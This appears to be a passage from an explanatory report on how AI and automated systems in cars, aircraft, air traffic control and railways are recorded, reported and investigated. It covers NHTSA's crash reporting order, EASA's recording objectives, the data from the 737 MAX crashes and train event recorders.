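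In 2025 NHTSA replaced the one-day reporting deadline with a five-day one, and dropped the scheduled updates and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It also removed some fields from the reports, ended most duplicate reporting by several companies, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only serious outcome. NHTSA estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319. Under the old deadline, NHTSA could send investigators while a car was still at the roadside or in a police yard. After five days, the owner may have repaired it.

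### The 2026 renewal

The order runs until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version. But US agencies also need approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from the public. On 6 March 2023, OMB approved the collection of these reports for three years. NHTSA asked for an extension on 4 March 2026, two days before the approval was due to expire. In May it asked for a "reinstatement" instead, which suggests that the approval had lapsed.

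Comments on the May request closed on 25 June 2026, and it is unclear whether OMB has since approved it. NHTSA's public files run to 15 May, so companies kept reporting in the meantime. But federal law excuses people from answering a request that lacks a valid OMB number, so a company that failed to report during a gap in approval might have a defence.

NHTSA received 14 comments on its March notice, four of them from one person. Most supported renewal. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting "essential". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) wanted five business days instead of five calendar days, and one commenter wanted to drop Level 2. Others asked for more data, including fleet mileage, near misses, traffic signal timing and finer detail on the operational design domain (ODD). Two proposals would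 have added independent verification. NHTSA's reply mentions tamper-evident ledgers, which are similar to the hash chains that protect a vehicle's log.

NHTSA made no changes. It kept Level 2 reporting because those reports had informed numerous investigations. It rejected verification because checking each report first would cause delay, and the order is meant to get reports while the evidence is fresh. That is a good reason not to verify reports before they are filed, but NHTSA could still audit a sample afterwards. Such audits seem worthwhile, given that Cruise's first report left out the dragging of a pedestrian.

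NHTSA's refusal to collect mileage is harder to defend for driverless fleets than for Level 2 cars. Robotaxi operators already know how far their cars drive, while some Level 2 manufacturers cannot tell how far their customers drive with assistance on. NHTSA said that collecting mileage would change the focus of the order and add to the burden, and that it can ask for the figure during an investigation. If each of the 67 ADS companies spent two hours a month on one mileage figure, the total would be about 1,600 hours a year, or 8% of the current burden.

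### Monitoring under the UN rules

UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart, GTR 26, give reports a larger role than the US order does. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts depend less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks), the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe), and monitoring and reporting in service. An authority would learn of a wrong assumption in the safety case mainly through in-service reports.

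Manufacturers would send short-term reports on individual serious occurrences and periodic reports on the whole fleet's performance. The US order has no equivalent of the periodic report. The UN classes also include events other than crashes, such as an ADS failing to reach a mitigated risk condition (normally a safe stop) when it needs to. In the United States, a car that stalls in a live lane does not have to be reported if there is no collision. The "critical" class covers serious outcomes, and the drafters put its thresholds and the report templates in a guidance document. No reports exist because neither text binds manufacturers yet.

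The May 2026 amendment that made camera images mandatory also added a deceleration of 4 m/s² to a table in the UN's global text, alongside wording on fallback to a mitigated risk condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The figure is probably a limit on how hard a car should brake in a controlled stop, rather than a trigger for a report, because Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses the same figure as the normal upper limit for braking during a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 24 metres. As a trigger, it would catch far more everyday braking than the 5 m/s² at which Chinese recorders save data.

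### Proposals to refine the classes

The drafting group met in Sydney in October 2026 to plan a second phase of work, and several members brought lists of corrections. The United Kingdom pointed out that the definition of "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also found undefined units, missing rows, and templates that divide the damaged areas of a vehicle in conflicting ways. An authority cannot add together reports from manufacturers that code the same damage differently.

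The European Commission proposed classes with objective, measurable criteria and a separate threshold for each category of vehicle for delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. Regulation 185 covers everything from heavy trucks to small quadricycles (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), and a single threshold would treat them very unequally. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 450 kg quadricycle at 20 km/h and the two move off together. The quadricycle gains about 15 km/h and the car loses less than 5. With a threshold of 8 km/h, the same crash with the same injuries would count if the quadricycle had the automated driving system but not if the car did.

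The Commission also wanted confidentiality rules for shared data, an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and a clearer split of duties between manufacturers and operators. That split would matter when a robotaxi firm buys its cars from a manufacturer, because the firm hears about incidents such as a blocked ambulance, while the manufacturer holds the software records.

### Why the better-logged fleet can look worse

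NHTSA expects reports of about 9,100 crashes a year, 5,425 involving automated driving systems (ADS) and 3,704 involving Level 2 assistance. The ADS total is higher, even though driverless cars are still rare and millions of cars have Level 2 systems, in large part because the reporting thresholds differ. Nearly half of the ADS reports, 2,615, would be monthly reports of minor damage, which Level 2 manufacturers never file. Without those, the ADS total would be 2,810, lower than the Level 2 total.

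Crash totals for individual companies are also hard to interpret without mileage. A robotaxi company with 300 crashes in 100 million miles has three crashes per million miles. A rival with 15 crashes in one million miles has one-twentieth as many crashes but five times the crash rate. Even rates can mislead if one company drives mostly on motorways and the other in city centres.

For Level 2 cars, mileage would not be enough. If a car has no telemetry, meaning automatic data transmission to the manufacturer, the company may never hear of a crash unless the owner makes contact, as NHTSA warns. Even then the owner may not mention that assistance was on. Here are two invented fleets that drive the same distance on the same roads:

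| | Fleet A, good telemetry | Fleet B, no telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with assistance on | 200 million | 200 million |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 100 | 200 |
| Share the manufacturer learns about | 95% | 10% |
| Reports to NHTSA | 95 | 20 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Fleet A appears almost five times as dangerous as Fleet B, but it is actually half as dangerous. Dividing by mileage doesn't correct this, because both fleets drove the same distance. This misleading comparison also gives Fleet B's manufacturer a reason not to install telemetry.

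If Tesla's share of Level 2 reports stays at about 85%, NHTSA's estimate implies about 3,150 Tesla reports a year and an average of 13 from each of the other 42 manufacturers. The count alone can't show how much of this gap comes from more driving, better telemetry or a higher crash rate. NHTSA could find out by randomly sampling police-reported air bag crashes for each make and checking the cars' records to see whether assistance was on. Cars would have to record this, as the NTSB has recommended.

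Duplicates distort the totals less. NHTSA expects 9,574 filings a year, of which 445 would be updates, so counting rows instead of crashes would overstate the total by about 5%. In the early years, every serious crash led to at least two filings because of the ten-day update. Two companies may also still report the same crash if they hold different information. NHTSA links such reports with a shared incident number, but the match can fail if the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong.

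When reporting thresholds change, counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 minor bumps in the year before June 2025 and 100 in the year after, and in 30 of them each year, another driver lightly scratches a stationary taxi. Those 30 no longer have to be reported after June 2025, so the fleet's minor reports would fall from 100 to 70 with no change in how the taxis drive, and the company could present the drop as progress. NHTSA had grounds for removing those 30, because in its experience such "fender benders" seldom lead to an investigation.

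### What press-based databases add

Public databases of AI incidents collect what becomes publicly known rather than relying on a legal duty to report. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans news reports, and the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also take submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", so a robotaxi that passes a school bus without touching anyone can qualify. The US order would not cover that case because it requires a physical impact. NHTSA therefore depended on news reports, the schools and its own questions to the company for information about Waymo's school-bus violations.

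Press coverage is a poor basis for counting incidents. A driverless taxi that hits a child near a school makes national news, but a car that stops on a motorway under driver assistance may get two paragraphs in a local paper, from a reporter who can't know the assistance was on. Early stories can also repeat a company's version, as when Cruise showed the media a clip that left out its car dragging a pedestrian. A mandatory report at least comes from someone who has the logs and can be penalised for lying.

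Official reports and news coverage are more useful together. The journalist who matched Tesla's redacted reports to local news learned from NHTSA whether the automation was on and from the newspapers what the circumstances were. Researchers could do this routinely if the databases stored the month, city and vehicle model in separate fields. However, Agarwal and Nene's proposed common form has no field for whether automation was on.

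Sidhu and colleagues ask whether recurrences of the same failure are one incident or many, and neither source settles the question. Waymo's violations could count as one incident, because one software release caused many of them, or as one incident per bus. An engineer looking for causes would prefer to count one incident, while a parent estimating the danger would want the number of buses.

### Near misses on the road

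Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but that no widely used system does so for AI. In aviation, pilots submit many of these reports confidentially. A driverless car has no driver to file a report, so someone has to define a near miss in terms that software can measure.

The European Commission tested some candidate measures of crash risk for the UN group, using data from SHRP2, a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Of those tested, distance to the vehicle ahead was best at telling crashes from normal driving. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Time to collision scored 0.832.

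Those scores are too low to justify a report every time the measure crosses a threshold. With the better score, a threshold might catch 80% of crashes but also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ended in a crash, it would flag about 25,000 harmless stretches for every crash it caught. The figures also come from human drivers, and an ADS may safely follow at distances that would be risky for a person.

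NHTSA's objection to the reporting burden is also reasonable if each near miss needs its own report. At the SHRP2 ratio, 9,100 crashes would imply about 34,000 near-crashes. At two hours per report, companies would spend about 68,000 hours a year reporting them, more than three times the current total for all reporting.

Monthly rates would take much less work to report, because software can calculate them. An operator could report how often its cars braked hard or came too close to other road users per thousand miles, separately for each software version. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and has one serious crash per million miles. If a new release raised that rate by half, it would take about two months to distinguish the increase from chance. A similar rise in close approaches, which happen thousands of times more often, would show within days. But a count of close approaches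 would have missed the school-bus violations, where no child was near the car, so operators would also need to count traffic violations.

### Does more reporting lead to learning?

Sidhu and colleagues argue that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. They distinguish reports that contain enough information for a causal analysis from reports that only identify events worth investigating. Reports under the US order are of the second kind, as NHTSA acknowledges. An analyst could not work out from the form why a car misjudged a cyclist, because it does not cover the objects the car detected, the approvals for its latest update or the question shown to a remote assistant. The analyst could only use the form to decide whether to request that information.

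At 9,574 filings a year, NHTSA has about 37 reports to read each working day. It says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, which is evidence that the reports are read. Determining whether they have also made crashes less frequent would require mileage data, which NHTSA does not collect.

In Waymo's school-bus recall, engineers learned about one fault and changed the software, but NHTSA counted more incidents after the repair than before it. At least one later violation had a different cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. A short cause code for each event, recorded with the software version, might have revealed that cause, which more reports of the original kind would not have done.

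Company monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Vehicle monitoring probably has a similar gap, since a car that does not recognise a school bus's stop arm will not log that it failed to stop for it. Bus drivers and police officers need a simple way to report what they see, and the operator needs to respond to their reports.

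The UN texts come only slightly closer to requiring anyone to act on the findings. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission reworded an explanation that links monitoring to software updates and improvement, removing the word "expected" so that it would not imply an obligation. In October it proposed explicit feedback loops, so that findings would lead to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. This would probably improve safety more than any of the other October proposals, because an authority that has to reopen an approval has to decide whether the repair worked.

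## How are AI systems in aircraft and air traffic control recorded?

For decades, airlines have had recorders that survive a crash, an independent investigator with the right to read them, and a way to report near misses. UN drafters are still negotiating these arrangements for cars. In aviation, their designers could assume that important decisions came either from a crew, whose words a microphone would pick up, or from software that engineers could read line by line, but components built with machine learning fit neither description.

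### What do flight recorders store?

A large airliner carries a flight data recorder (FDR) and a cockpit voice recorder (CVR). The FDR stores measurements called parameters, such as altitude, airspeed, control positions and the autopilot's mode. US rules list 88 parameters for most airliners built since August 2002, and many aircraft record more than 1,000. The CVR stores the crew's speech, radio calls and background sounds.

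A flight data recorder (FDR) holds at least the last 25 hours of flight. Many cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) hold only two hours, although ICAO and the EU have required 25 on new large airliners since 2021, and the US Congress ordered the same in 2024. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Nobody stopped the CVR after landing, so it recorded over the whole event.

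Both recorders keep their data in a protected memory unit. The usual specification is ED-112, from EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. Its tests imitate different kinds of crash:

| Hazard | Test of the memory unit |
|---|---|
| Impact | A shock of 3,400 g lasting 6.5 milliseconds |
| Piercing | A 227 kg weight with a steel pin, falling 3 metres |
| Crushing | About 22 kilonewtons, the weight of a large car, for five minutes |
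| Fire | 1,100°C for an hour and, in a separate test, 260°C for ten hours |
| Deep water | The pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres |

Under ICAO's Annex 13, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. The countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer can each send a representative with access to the evidence, and the manufacturer's engineers take part as advisers. The manufacturer therefore helps to interpret the data but does not control it, whereas Tesla controlled the data after the Key Largo crash. Investigators should read the recorders without delay, send a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, publish the final report within a year.

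### Automatic commands on the 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how much an FDR can reveal about software. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers, not AI. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time.

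Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Its flight data recorder (FDR) held 1,790 parameters from 19 flights. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The FDR stored automatic trim commands separately from the pilots' own, so investigators could see the software push the nose down and the pilots trim it back up more than 20 times. Data from earlier flights showed that the error began after mechanics replaced the sensor the day before the crash. The FDR data did not show why the replacement sensor was wrong, but tests and repair records pointed to a calibration error in a workshop.

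Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The preliminary report describes four automatic nose-down commands. The stabiliser did not move after the third, which is consistent with the crew having cut power to its motor. It moved after the fourth, when the motor had power again. If the flight data recorder had stored only commands, investigators would probably have concluded that MCAS pushed the nose down four times. They would have missed the third attempt if it had stored only the stabiliser's position.

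The flight data recorder's log of automatic trim commands did not show which function issued them, and other functions on the 737 besides MCAS also trim automatically. Investigators identified MCAS by checking the commands against the flap and autopilot settings and the rules for when MCAS acts. This worked because the rules were short and the recorder held the sensor reading that triggered MCAS.

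### What would be missing for a learned component?

Suppose an airliner has a camera-based landing aid. A trained network finds the runway in each image and sends the aircraft's position relative to it to the autopilot. On a wet evening with a low sun, the aircraft drifts left and touches down beside the runway. Today's FDR would show the drift, the autopilot's mode and the command to turn left. It would probably lack these records:

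| Missing record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Camera images | Whether glare hid the runway or the network misread a clear view |
| Confidence | Whether the autopilot used an estimate that the network had marked as doubtful |
| Model version | Which network the engineers should test afterwards |
| Design domain status | Whether anyone had shown that the network works in such conditions |

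The images are missing mainly because FDRs were designed when memory was scarce. An FDR that takes 1,024 twelve-bit readings a second writes about 140 megabytes in 25 hours. One camera taking ten 300-kilobyte images a second would fill that space in about 46 seconds. But the images from a three-minute approach would take up only 540 megabytes, which a modern memory chip can easily hold, so a recorder could store images whenever the landing aid is in use.

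The last row of the table needs two entries. The operational design domain (ODD) might require daylight and five kilometres of visibility, which this approach would meet, but the training data might contain hardly any images of a low sun reflecting off wet tarmac. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data behind a learned component. Engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. A log could therefore correctly record "inside ODD" based on the weather even though the images were unlike those in the training data.

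### EASA's recording objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the most detailed proposals for filling these gaps. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people and can act automatically under their oversight. It is guidance in anticipation of later rules. It separates three uses of recorded data:

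| Purpose | Who uses the data | Crash-protected recorder? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The airline or other operator | Not needed |
| Checking that the design still performs as approved | The company that applied for approval | Not needed |
| Investigating an accident or incident | Official safety investigators | Needed if the system is on an aircraft |

The second use includes looking for drift, a gradual shift in the inputs away from the conditions the designers assumed. For instance, if airports replaced their runway lights with a new type, the landing aid's performance could decline over months without any single approach looking alarming.

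Six numbered objectives cover what the system should measure and record. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate its level of confidence in its output. Under EXP-05, it should check that its inputs are within the ODD in both range and distribution, and the distribution check is the one that might detect the glare. Under EXP-06 and EXP-07, it should also check that its outputs stay within set performance limits and that confidence stays at the specified level. Under EXP-08, the results of these three checks are among the data to record. Under EXP-09, there should be a means to record and retrieve whatever is needed to explain, after the operation, how the system behaved and interacted with its user.

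EASA also lists ways to meet EXP-09. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system runs, so that it does not depend on a trigger. After an accident, investigators should be able to use the data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, spot unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication between the user and the system broke down. EASA notes that identifying such a breakdown may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. NTSB has not published such an image for the remote worker who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin. Investigators should also get the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a readable form.

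The confidence and domain checks could still be lost in a crash. EXP-08 includes them in the data for routine monitoring, which needs no crash protection. The separate list for accident investigation is broad enough to cover them but does not name them, so an applicant could store them on an ordinary memory card that could burn in a crash. Neither list names the model version. An airline's maintenance records should show which software an aircraft carried, but an identifier stored with each flight's data would be quicker to check and harder to dispute. EASA says a dedicated recorder is often preferable to having the AI system record itself, for much the same reasons as in a car.

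EASA wants the system's behaviour to be explained as well as its data recorded. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) summarises EASA's three types of explanation, which are for developers, users, and those who govern and maintain the system afterwards. For image networks, EASA mentions methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an output. In the landing example, a map might highlight a bright streak beside the runway. That would be a reason to replay the approach with the streak removed, but the map alone would not prove that the streak caused the drift.

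### Where do the European rules stand?

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal, which EASA's page presents as a response to the EU AI Act, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Airlines and manufacturers do not have to comply with either proposal yet.

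In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The proposal would also stop safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Engineers would train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change. If the network cannot change between updates, investigators can normally rerun an approach using just the version number and the stored images. If it learned in flight, the recorder would also have to save a copy of the network as it was at that moment.

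EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. Investigators would have no crew to interview and perhaps no cockpit conversation to play back, so the system's data would have to supply most of the account. Removing even one of two pilots would lose some of this evidence, because pilots explain their intentions aloud to each other. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA on smaller crews, observe that current safety methods rely on handing control to a human when automation encounters a problem.

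The first approvals will probably be for simpler functions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection.

### The FAA roadmap and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and it plans to begin with low-risk uses. It also advises against describing AI in human terms, so that responsibility stays with designers and users. But the roadmap sets a direction for policy and has no counterpart to EXP-09, so it doesn't specify what American manufacturers should record.

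Both agencies want to rely on an industry standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, created in 2019, is writing it. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development after June 2026 had passed, and the target is now December 2026.

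The standard covers how engineers develop a machine-learning system and show that it is safe, not what a recorder stores. Existing aviation software follows the DO-178C standard, under which engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and back. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this tracing fails for neural networks, because their behaviour comes from the training process and the resulting numerical weights, and the requirements specify neither.

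An investigator would need both the recorder data and the model's development files. The recorder gives the model version, and the files for that version should show which images the engineers used to train and test it. If the incident happened on a wet runway with a low sun and none of the images showed those conditions, the investigator has a likely cause and a fix to recommend.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it offers an investigator |
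|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | A list of what to record and how to retrieve it |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | Traceable records and fixed models |
| FAA roadmap | Policy plan since 2024 | The distinction between learned and learning AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Due this month | Evidence of how engineers built and tested the model |

Some subjects will take longer to address, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE's work programme schedules a report for June 2027 on how the standard should treat this method, which researchers are already using to develop tools for air traffic controllers.

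### Why do crews report their own mistakes?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded with a reporting programme, but pilots hesitated to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in an account, with a name and address on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, then removes identifying details from the account and adds it to a public database. If the reporter broke a rule by accident and filed within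 ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. EU law also protects people who report occurrences, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

Such reports could reveal failures of a learned component that its own monitors miss. Suppose the landing aid drifted left in low sun and the captain disconnected it at 300 metres. An automatic search of the flight data might find nothing, because the network's confidence was high, nothing exceeded a limit and the landing was normal, but the captain's two-paragraph report would describe the problem.

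Nobody can calculate a failure rate from voluntary reports, and the anonymity that protects reporters also prevents outsiders from asking them questions. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, several US pilots filed reports about the aircraft, and one captain called the flight manual inadequate. The reports were public, but they got little attention until journalists found them after the second crash.

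The law also protects recordings. Annex 13 bars the use of cockpit voice recordings for anything but the investigation, unless the competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. In the United States the NTSB may not publish the audio, though it can release the relevant parts of a transcript. The public and the victims' families therefore depend on what investigators choose to include. They are still better off than with Tesla's redacted crash reports, because an independent agency has heard the whole recording and publishes its findings.

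Pilots want to extend this protection to the data that AI systems collect. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that pilot data should be safe from punitive or commercial use, that its use should require pilots' collective consent, and that pilots should share in any profit. The first demand is the strongest. A pilot who fears discipline may speak less openly in the cockpit, whereas a network's confidence values are the same whoever reads them. The law could therefore protect voices and workstation images while giving courts and regulators easier access to the software's inputs and outputs. This would be practical if the two kinds of data were kept in separate files from the start. Conversations between a pilot and a talking assistant would be harder to separate, because what each says makes sense only alongside the other's words.

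### Recording an adviser to a controller

Air traffic control centres record radar data along with radio and telephone calls, and ICAO requires them to keep these recordings for at least 30 days. Together, the recordings show where every aircraft was and what the controller told its pilots, but not what a software tool displayed.

Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same height. At 10:02:10 an AI tool suggests turning the first one 10 degrees left, and at 10:02:14 the controller gives that instruction. The radio recording would be identical if the controller had followed the suggestion, had already decided on the turn, or had missed the suggestion while looking at another screen. If the controller had ignored the suggestion, the recording would contain no trace of it. The log therefore needs to include the traffic data the tool received, its prediction for each aircraft, every suggestion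 with its confidence and the time it appeared, the controller's response and the model version. The four seconds between the suggestion and the instruction are a useful clue to how carefully the controller checked, but not proof, since an experienced controller might have seen the conflict a minute earlier.

The record also has to show who had authority, a question that had already arisen with conventional automation. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The controller told one crew to descend, and seconds later their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. That crew followed the controller, while the other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. The controller could not see what either system had advised. ICAO afterwards clarified that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system if it conflicts with the controller.

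Officials have so far said that people will make the decisions when AI tools are used. In September 2026 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, promised that AI would enter the national airspace gradually and under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Pilots' groups go further. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) says that humans must keep full control and accountability in all operations, and the ECA warns against rules that might give AI even limited authority. EASA's Level 2 already allows automatic decisions under human oversight, so this disagreement will probably return with the second European proposal.

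The FAA's new SMART tool, from Air Space Intelligence, gives advice on managing congestion. The agency began using it over Washington on 21 September 2026. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia was sceptical, but a conversation with the FAA's administrator eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Other critics told Rose that the $875 million programme would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

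By mid-November the FAA was already extending the tool to all 22 of its control centres. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, or between three and four a day, saving 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These figures are encouraging evidence about delays but little evidence about safety. To judge the tool's advice, an auditor would also need records of the suggestions that staff rejected, their reasons, and any rerouting that caused trouble in a neighbouring sector.

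### Project Bluebird's first test

British researchers have run simulations to test AI agents that issue instructions themselves rather than just giving advice. The work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute (*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report that the project built a digital copy of UK airspace and adapted the assessment that NATS uses for trainee controllers. They argue that expert controllers have to judge the agents because good controlling is too hard to reduce to numbers. Developers of automated cars, by contrast, have relied heavily on generating large sets of test scenarios.

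In the first trials, the agent handled historical traffic in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers worked the sector above, according to Aerospace America. The controllers then commented on its performance. The agent failed, and in the magazine of CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade body, the project team blames a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. The team plans to make the code run faster and test the agent again.

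That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the developers, and the repeat test will be better evidence. Until then, logs could also test it. If each entry records when the traffic data arrived and when the agent's instruction was ready, an assessor can separate good instructions that came too late from bad ones. A log of only the instructions would not show the difference, and a replay on a faster computer could make the agent look better than it was. A late instruction can be wrong because an aircraft at a typical cruising speed of 450 knots covers more than two kilometres in ten seconds.

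## How are AI systems in rail and road traffic control recorded and restricted?

Long before anyone connected learned components to railways and traffic signals, both had devices that limit what a controller can do. A train protection system brakes a train that exceeds its limits, and a monitor in the roadside cabinet shuts off the normal signals if two conflicting roads get a green light at once. These devices follow short rules that engineers can check, so they can restrain a learned component without anyone having to explain its behaviour. Existing records are less suited to AI because they mostly cover what the equipment did and leave out what a learned component detected or recommended.

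### What does a train's event recorder store?

In the United States, 49 CFR 229.135 requires an event recorder in the lead locomotive of any train that runs faster than 30 mph. The recorder must log at least speed, direction, time, distance, throttle position, the use of each type of brake, and the signal shown in the cab, if the locomotive has cab signals. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Event Recorders* (2005) added a requirement for new locomotives to have a hardened memory module that can preserve its data through a set sequence of tests.

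Recorders on locomotives built since October 2006 must also let investigators tell whether a brake command came from the engineer's controls or involved an on-board computer. This is the most useful entry for investigating AI, because it helps investigators decide whether to start with a person or with software. It doesn't identify which program issued the brake command, much as the 737 MAX's recorder stored automatic trim commands but not the function that issued them.

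The US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) also covers cameras in the lead locomotives of passenger trains. The images must carry an accurate time and date, and authorised railway staff must have a convenient way to download them.

In Europe, the international standard for on-board recorders is IEC 62625-1. EU operating rules require trains to record data including speed, emergency braking, door controls, and any isolation or override of on-board signalling equipment. Trains that use the European Train Control System (ETCS), which sends speed limits and permission to proceed to the cab, also keep a "juridical" record for legal and safety inquiries. It holds the messages the train received from the track and the control centre, the driver's actions, and the computer's brake commands. Each entry includes the time and the train's position, speed, and operating mode.

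A failure on the Cambrian line in Wales in October 2017 shows why it matters to record the messages sent to trains. A signalling computer restarted one evening and stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, although the signallers' screen listed them as loaded. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a train approached a level crossing the next day at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. A log of the screen alone would have misled investigators, but a train's own record of messages can show that no limit arrived. The software was conventional, but a learned component that relied on the same screen would have had the same false information.

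### Train protection and learned obstacle detection

Railways describe automation in grades:

| Grade of automation | Who does what |
|---|---|
| GoA 1 | A driver drives, and a protection system brakes if the train exceeds its limits |
| GoA 2 | Software drives between stations, while a driver watches the track and can take over |
| GoA 3 | Nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant on board can deal with doors and emergencies |
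| GoA 4 | The train needs no staff on board |

Driverless metros have run at GoA 4 for decades on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Their operators keep people and objects off the line with fences, tunnels and often platform doors. The protection system calculates when the train must brake from its speed, its braking power and the distance to the next limit. It doesn't detect objects on the track, so it would not brake for a fallen tree.

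On an open main line, a person or a system has to watch for obstacles, and developers use learned software for this task. It has to detect obstacles much farther away than a car does, because a train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. If a camera has a 30-degree view and 4,000 pixels across, a person half a metre wide at that distance covers fewer than three pixels. Compressing the recorded images to save space could erase the pixels that investigators need, so the recorder should keep the area around the track at full resolution. The record should also include the detections, their confidence and the model version, as it should for a car.

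The most cautious design lets the detector request braking but never extend the train's permission to proceed. A false alarm then delays the train and may cause standing passengers to fall, but it cannot send the train into an occupied section of track. This design does not help if the detector misses a person, and at GoA 4 there would be no driver to notice them.

### ARGO: what must an inspection AI prove?

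Inspecting trains in a depot avoids the problem of stopping distance, but a missed defect can still cause an accident later. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes ARGO, a project to partly automate the visual inspection of Deutsche Bahn's high-speed trains. A robot with five cameras photographs the underside of a train. Software trained on images of undamaged parts could then give each new image an anomaly score, which rises the more the image differs from normal. A torn electrical connection, for example, scores high. This method suits the task because most inspections find nothing wrong, so the railway could never collect enough pictures of defects to train on.

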